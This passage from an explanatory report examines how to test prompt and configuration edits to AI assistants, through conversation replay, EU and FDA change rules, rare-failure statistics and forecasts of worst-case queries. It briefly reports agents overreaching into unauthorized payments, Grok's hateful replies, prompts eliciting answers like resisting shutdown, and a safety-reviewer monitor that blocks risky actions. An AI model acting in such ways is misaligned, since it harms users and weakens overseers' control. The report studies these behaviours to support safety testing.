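Replay has a clear advantage for small configuration changes, which can be released within days to traffic much like the conversations they were tested on. A new model may attract new uses. Williams and colleagues found that, in the typical category, rates varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, so they suggest sampling the most recent conversations. They also note that system prompt updates and other adjustments during a deployment confound this comparison. Some of the weekly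 variation may therefore come from prompt edits and some from changes in what users asked. Replaying one week's prefixes under both the old and new prompts would separate the two.

### What would break

**Earlier turns come from the old configuration.** If a new prompt asks for short answers, a prefix from the middle of a conversation will still contain several long ones, and the model may imitate them. The replay would then understate the edit's effect. The error could be large, since in Rodríguez Salgado's experiments the same added sentence was harmless or dangerous depending on the record of earlier actions. The developer can check for this by comparing the edit's effect on prefixes with no earlier replies to its effect on longer ones. If the effect shrinks as conversations get longer, imitation may be the cause, though longer conversations also differ in subject. A mixture of old turns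 and new instructions is realistic for conversations already under way when the edit takes effect.

Few prefixes will call for a new tool, because nobody has asked for it yet, and the tool simulator has no past results to copy. To test the tool, developers would have to write requests for it or release it to a few users first. Removing a tool causes the opposite problem, because earlier turns contain calls to a tool that no longer exists. OpenAI similarly warns that, for model releases, old traffic may not match use after a major product change or a new tool.

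**A single replayed response can't show how users adapt to a change.** A shorter answer may lead to more follow-up questions, and a chatbot that swears may attract people who want to make it swear. Simulating extra turns didn't help for ordinary ChatGPT use when the model changed, but that result may not hold for a public bot like Grok, whose bad replies drew more abuse within hours.

**The prefix may leave out conditions that affect the model's behavior.** A replay that rebuilt the text of a conversation but not the elapsed time would have missed Anthropic's reasoning bug, which appeared only after an hour of inactivity. Putting today's date in the system prompt of an old conversation could also change the model's answer or hint that it is being tested.

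Replay would probably have caught the July problem with Grok. At the rates assumed earlier, replaying 100,000 random posts would produce about 100 hateful replies, if the replay used the updated software. The effect of the word limits in Claude Code would have been harder to catch. Replay could have shown that the notes between tool calls got shorter, but a grader would also have had to judge, without an answer key, whether the work got worse.

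### Published tests closest to a prompt change

OpenAI's replay of internal coding tasks comes close to testing a configuration change, but the model and the system prompt changed together. GPT-6 Astra received 34 serious flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, a difference too large to be chance. Because each model ran with its own system prompt, the result doesn't reveal how much of the difference came from the prompts.

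In another experiment, OpenAI kept the models fixed and added a confirmation policy to their instructions, telling an agent when to ask the user before acting. It used constructed office tasks instead of real conversations. The share of tasks with a harmful outcome, such as an unauthorized payment, fell from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Because the same edit can affect two models so differently, a developer would need to repeat a replay after every change of model. OpenAI has also observed that system prompts stressing persistence can make GPT-5.6 Sol's overreach more pronounced.

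A small test from September 2026 used real requests to compare prompts. Codex has a safety reviewer, a separate model that approves or blocks risky actions by the agent. OpenAI adapted the reviewer's instructions for its always-on agents, called dots. It replayed 5,000 unedited requests from employees' traffic to measure how often the reviewer blocked an action under different instructions. To measure the share of bad actions the reviewer caught, OpenAI used a separate set of real sessions, edited so that an action became unacceptable.

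This is the easiest form of the design described above. The reviewer gives one verdict on a finished record, so no user can react and no tool has to be simulated. This case doesn't show whether replay can forecast an assistant's behavior under a new prompt in open conversation.

A company with dated prompts and stored conversations could test that on edits it has already released. For each edit, it would replay conversations from the week before under the old and new prompts, then compare the predicted change with the change in its logs after release. Repeating this for a few dozen edits would show how often replay is more accurate than a forecast of no change.

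## Rules for approving changed systems, and the problem of rare failures

Whether a developer must gather evidence before releasing an edit depends mainly on what the product is for. The maker of an insulin assistant has to follow legal rules about changes, while the maker of a general chatbot has much more freedom. Under all the rules compared here, somebody has to judge what a change will do before deciding how much to test it. Even after thorough testing, a failure too rare to appear in a million test conversations can still happen hundreds of times a day in a popular product.

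### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets strict requirements on accuracy, robustness, human oversight and other matters for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps to treat patients. The provider, usually the company that sells the system, must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets them. A later change is a substantial modification, and requires a new assessment, if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank analysis that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, examines how these rules would apply to software updates.

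The definition is already law, but the duties that depend on it don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation of July 8, 2026, amended the Act. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, systems that are high-risk because of their use must comply by December 2, 2027, and those covered by product regulation by August 2, 2028. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

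The definition doesn't name prompts or tools. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory text, gives changes of operating system or software architecture as examples. It also refers to any change that "may affect" compliance, while the binding definition refers to one that does. A provider could therefore act on a forecast under the recital's wording but would need to know the result under the definition's.

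CERRE recommends that the guidelines list the kinds of change that can matter, including new tools, agent scaffolding (another name for the harness) and "revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities". A provider who read that last phrase literally could overlook an edit like Claude Code's word limits, which did harm without unlocking any new capability.

CERRE gives an example close to a configuration change, in which a company uses the vendor's settings page to adjust how a hiring system weighs candidates' qualities and to lower the cutoff for its shortlist. The system may then carry different risks even though its code and training data are unchanged. Whether this is a substantial modification may depend on how much the vendor's original assessment anticipated. A prompt can also make a system high-risk. A company that builds a tool around a general chatbot, with a prompt template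 for ranking CVs, becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties.

General chatbots normally have no conformity assessment to compare a change against, so the rule probably would not have covered Grok's old instructions or Claude Code's word limits, even if it had been in force.

CERRE points to EU guidance on product rules, under which a provider doing a new assessment can skip tests of aspects that the modification doesn't affect. For a prompt edit, the provider would have to forecast which aspects those are, and several experiments found that edits changed behavior they didn't mention.

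### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

Since 2025, developers of the most capable models have had separate duties under the AI Act. They can show compliance by using the EU's Code of Practice, which is voluntary (Latham & Watkins, *EU AI Act*, 2025). The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to models with systemic risk and not to AI systems, but its signatories recognize that risk assessment should include the system architecture and other software around the model, as far as they can reasonably foresee them.

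An appendix to the Code requires evaluations to match the model's expected use, including its scaffolding, tools and prompt engineering, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Under the Code, a model's documentation should also include its system prompts. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* suggests checking whether a developer has left any out, and whether the prompts it supplies conflict with those that outsiders have extracted.

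A prompt edit doesn't clearly trigger a new assessment, though. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says developers go through the full risk process before major decisions, such as releasing a new model or significantly updating an existing one. Signatories should also revise their safety frameworks after significant changes "in the model or its environment", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Giving a model access to payment tools could plausibly qualify, but the developer is the first to judge whether a change is significant. xAI's risk framework, described earlier, is similarly unclear about prompt edits.

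A report by the EU's Joint Research Centre discusses how to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. Regulators could compare the behavior of the two versions directly, or use proxies based on how the developer altered the model. Only the direct comparison could detect the effect of a prompt edit, because editing a prompt doesn't alter the model.

### Change control plans for medical devices

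The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed rules of the three, and they are in force. Many medical devices reach the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already sold. The maker must file a new submission if it later makes a major change to the device's intended use, or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

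A maker can get a predetermined change control plan authorized along with the device, then make the listed changes without a new submission for each. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely impact. The guidance isn't binding, but the plans have a basis in statute. The six worked examples in the 2024 version include software for skin lesions and ventilator settings but no conversational assistant.

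FDA has since cleared UpDoc, an assistant with such a plan. It helps adults with type 2 diabetes follow an insulin plan their clinician has set up, and patients can report blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or chat. The maker calls it the first cleared software device with patient-facing large language models, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. In *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, Innolitics infers from a patent and FDA's documents that the language model handles the conversation while a separate clinical algorithm works out the dose.

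FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists what UpDoc's plan allows:

- adjustments to default values and clinical definitions
- updated references to insulin products
- new insulin-dosing features
- improvements to the interface, such as new languages
- new ways of entering data

Each change must pass every regression test and leave the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same data always produce the same dose. Clinical experts must also review each change. Neither the conversation model nor its prompt appears in any of the categories.

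### A length limit in an insulin assistant

Suppose a company sells an assistant with the same design and authorized plan. Patients complain that it talks too much, so an engineer adds a line to its system prompt that limits replies to 30 words.

The dosing code hasn't changed, but it depends on what the agent records. In UpDoc, if a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan doesn't cover, the system locks and the patient is told to seek medical attention. If a terser agent stops asking about symptoms, or takes "a bit shaky" to mean that nothing is wrong, the code may raise a dose that it should have withheld. CERRE describes the same danger in a hospital, where an approved update to one vendor's risk score makes another vendor's alarm system less reliable, even though the alarm system itself hasn't changed.

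The company first checks its plan. The closest category is interface improvements, which covers changes to the app's appearance that improve usability "without affecting functionality". The engineer would find it hard to defend putting shorter replies in this category, because the agent's questions are one of the ways the device collects safety information.

The general rule applies to an edit outside the plan. Because the intended use is the same, the company has to decide whether the edit could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If it could, the company needs a new 510(k) before release. FDA (2025) warns in UpDoc's clearance letter that failing to submit a required 510(k) would make the device legally adulterated and misbranded. If the company concludes that the edit could not significantly affect either, it can release the edit after reviewing, approving and documenting the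 change internally.

So the company makes the first decision and needs evidence for it. It could run simulated patients who mention symptoms in many different ways, under both prompts, and count how often the agent fails to record one. To be 95% confident that the new prompt misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 symptoms, the company needs about 3,000 such conversations with no misses. The agent could pass all 200 regression cases and still miss 1.5% of symptoms. A perfect score is also weaker evidence for a language model than for dosing code, because a case that the model fails on 5% of runs will pass a single run 95% of the time.

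FDA is considering rules that would fit this edit better. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that doesn't change policy. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper lists prompts, retrieval strategies and guardrails among the parts of a device that may change. Its options for controlling changes range from internal documentation to prior FDA authorization.

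*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies with FDA submissions, reports that the agency would evaluate the finished device "as configured", not the underlying model alone. A modified device might then have to repeat its original benchmarks. Under such a rule, the length limit would be an obvious candidate for retesting. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, a trade news report, the FDA's paper received more than 500 comments, so the details could change a lot.

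| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | FDA device rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a new assessment | An unforeseen change that affects compliance or modifies the purpose | A new model or a significant update | A major change in intended use, or one that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an authorized plan covers it |
| Are prompts or tools named? | Not in the definition | In the rules on testing and documentation | Not in the trigger, but prompts appear in the 2026 discussion paper |
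| Evidence required | A new conformity assessment, focused on what changed | Evaluations that match expected use | A new submission, or the tests in the plan |
| Who judges first | Provider | Developer | Manufacturer |
| Status in December 2026 | Duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Voluntary way to meet duties already in force | In force |

### What a million clean conversations can show

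If a system fails in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

After a million conversations without a failure, the bound is about 3 failures per million. A product with 100 million conversations a day could therefore have anywhere from zero to about 300 failures a day and still be consistent with the test. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would require 300 million conversations without a failure for every edit, which is three days of the product's entire traffic. Replaying 100,000 conversations without a failure would leave the bound at 3,000 failures a day.

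Even these figures hold only if the trials are independent. A million conversations might consist of 1,000 prompts, each run 1,000 times. If one prompt in 500 always triggers the failure, there is a 13% chance that the 1,000 prompts include none that do. The developer would then see no failures in a million trials, although the system would fail in 2,000 of every million real conversations.

The test conversations also have to represent real use after the edit, including hostile threads like those that triggered Grok's bad behavior and conversations with any new users the edit attracts.

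Finally, the grader has to detect the failure. If it catches only a share s of failures, the bound becomes 3/(ns), so a grader that misses half of them doubles the bound to 600 a day. Developers can check a grader by planting known failures, but by the same arithmetic, a grader that catches all of 60 planted failures could still miss 5% of failures in general.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

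A test record with no failures doesn't show how likely each query was to cause one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this likelihood as each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behavior. A query that gets a safe answer 99 times in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1%, even if its one response in the test was safe.

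For each query with elicitation probability p, they compute a score:

ψ = −log(−log p).

Let Q(n) be the score that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large values, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

log(1/n) = aQ(n) + b.

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n. They then convert the predicted score back into a probability.

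Suppose, with invented numbers, that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. As powers of ten these are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², so the exponent halves when the number of queries grows tenfold. If the pattern continues, one query in 10,000 has at least 10⁻¹, or 10%, and one in 100,000 has at least 10⁻⁰·⁵, or about 32%. A developer whose worst query in a test of 1,000 failed 1% of the time should therefore expect a deployment of 100,000 queries to include one that fails about a third of the time.

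In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues used queries that asked older Claude models how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low matter most for safety because they give false reassurance.

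The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, much more than the 72% figure suggests, so some must have been off by a factor of thousands. Many of the probabilities were tiny, though, so even an error that large could be small in absolute terms. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little computing but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller, more realistic test that sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, forecasts of the worst query's probability were off by an average of 17 percentage points.

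In one experiment, researchers generated 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities. They measured how likely each prompt was to make the model choose a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question, such as resisting shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability any prompt would produce on a question were off by 5 percentage points on average. Developers most need a forecast when no prompt in the test sample has pushed the probability above 50%, and in those cases the average error rose to 14 points.

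A company whose customers write thousands of system prompts could use this method to estimate how bad the worst one will be, but not to identify it. An engineer's edit isn't a random draw from a collection of generated prompts, so the result is weak evidence about any particular edit.

### Whether the forecast survives an edit

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they didn't study what happens when the distributions differ. Williams and colleagues found at OpenAI that misbehavior varied from week to week, which is a reason to doubt the assumption.

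A configuration change can also alter the elicitation probability of every query, even if users send the same messages. In the invented example, suppose an edit halves every exponent, so that a query at 0.01% moves to 1% and a query at 1% moves to 10%. Ten times as many queries now exceed any given level of risk. The forecast for one query in 100,000 should now be 56%, but a developer using the old line would still expect 32%. This kind of change is fairly easy to detect because it affects all the queries, so a modest new test would show it.

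An edit that affects only a small group of conversations is much harder to catch. For example, the consistency sentence in Rodríguez Salgado's experiments became dangerous when the record showed harmful earlier actions. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains such a record. A random test of 1,000 conversations would have about a 90% chance of including none. The ten highest scores would then come from conversations that the edit barely affects, so refitting the line would change almost nothing. But a deployment of 100,000 conversations would include about ten with such a record, and the model would do harm in nearly all of them.

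The developer therefore has to measure the probabilities again after an edit, and should add conversations where the new instruction might be misapplied. Sampling 100 responses to each of 1,000 queries takes 100,000 runs. Jones and colleagues also suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment, which would keep the forecast closer to current use.

### Deciding how much to test

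No developer can run 300 million conversations for every edit, so developers need some way to sort edits. The FDA's plans do this by separating changes the agency has reviewed in advance from those that may need a new submission. Forecasts can help decide where to spend a testing budget. Jones and colleagues tested this on a choice between many attacks written by a cheap model and fewer written by an expensive one. In 63% of cases, the forecast identified the option that found the riskier query, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

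A modest predictor can therefore be worth using to choose what to test first, but its forecasts are a much weaker reason to skip testing altogether. The invented predictor described earlier missed 4 of 20 harmful edits, and a favorable forecast from it cuts the chance that an edit is harmful from 2% to about 0.5%. A team that released 100 edits with favorable forecasts, without testing them, would still have about a 40% chance of releasing at least one harmful edit.

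The team would also struggle to learn from its mistakes. If it tests only the edits its predictor flags, users will encounter the harmful edits the predictor misses before the team does. The team could fully test a random sample of the unflagged edits, but with 4 harmful edits among 788, testing 100 would give it less than a 50% chance of finding any of them.

People who want to release an edit also have some control over how it is classified. CERRE calls the breadth of the first conformity assessment a strategic choice for providers, because a broader one reduces the need for reassessment later. Medical device makers have a similar reason to propose broad change plans. The FDA can refuse a plan that is too vague, but a company's internal forecast that an edit is harmless may never get outside review.

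Monitoring after release can also catch mistakes. The FDA is asking whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics supports this trade because a study before release covers one version at one moment, while monitoring continues. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, writes that in her experience the agency has been reluctant to make it, although earlier guidance allowed it.

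Monitoring works well for common problems, but random checks are slow to find rare ones. If 300 of a product's 100 million daily conversations are failures, reviewers who read 10,000 random conversations a day would find one about once a month. By then, about 10,000 failures would have occurred. Users might report the problem or an automatic filter might flag it sooner, if they could recognize it.

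The harm a mistake could do is therefore a better basis than a forecast for setting the minimum amount of testing. FDA's discussion paper would rank devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. According to Innolitics, it places advice on adjusting basal (long-acting) insulin high on that scale. Under such a scheme, the company with the insulin assistant would run its 3,000 symptom conversations even if it forecast that the 30-word limit would be harmless, and a worrying forecast could lead it to add more tests.
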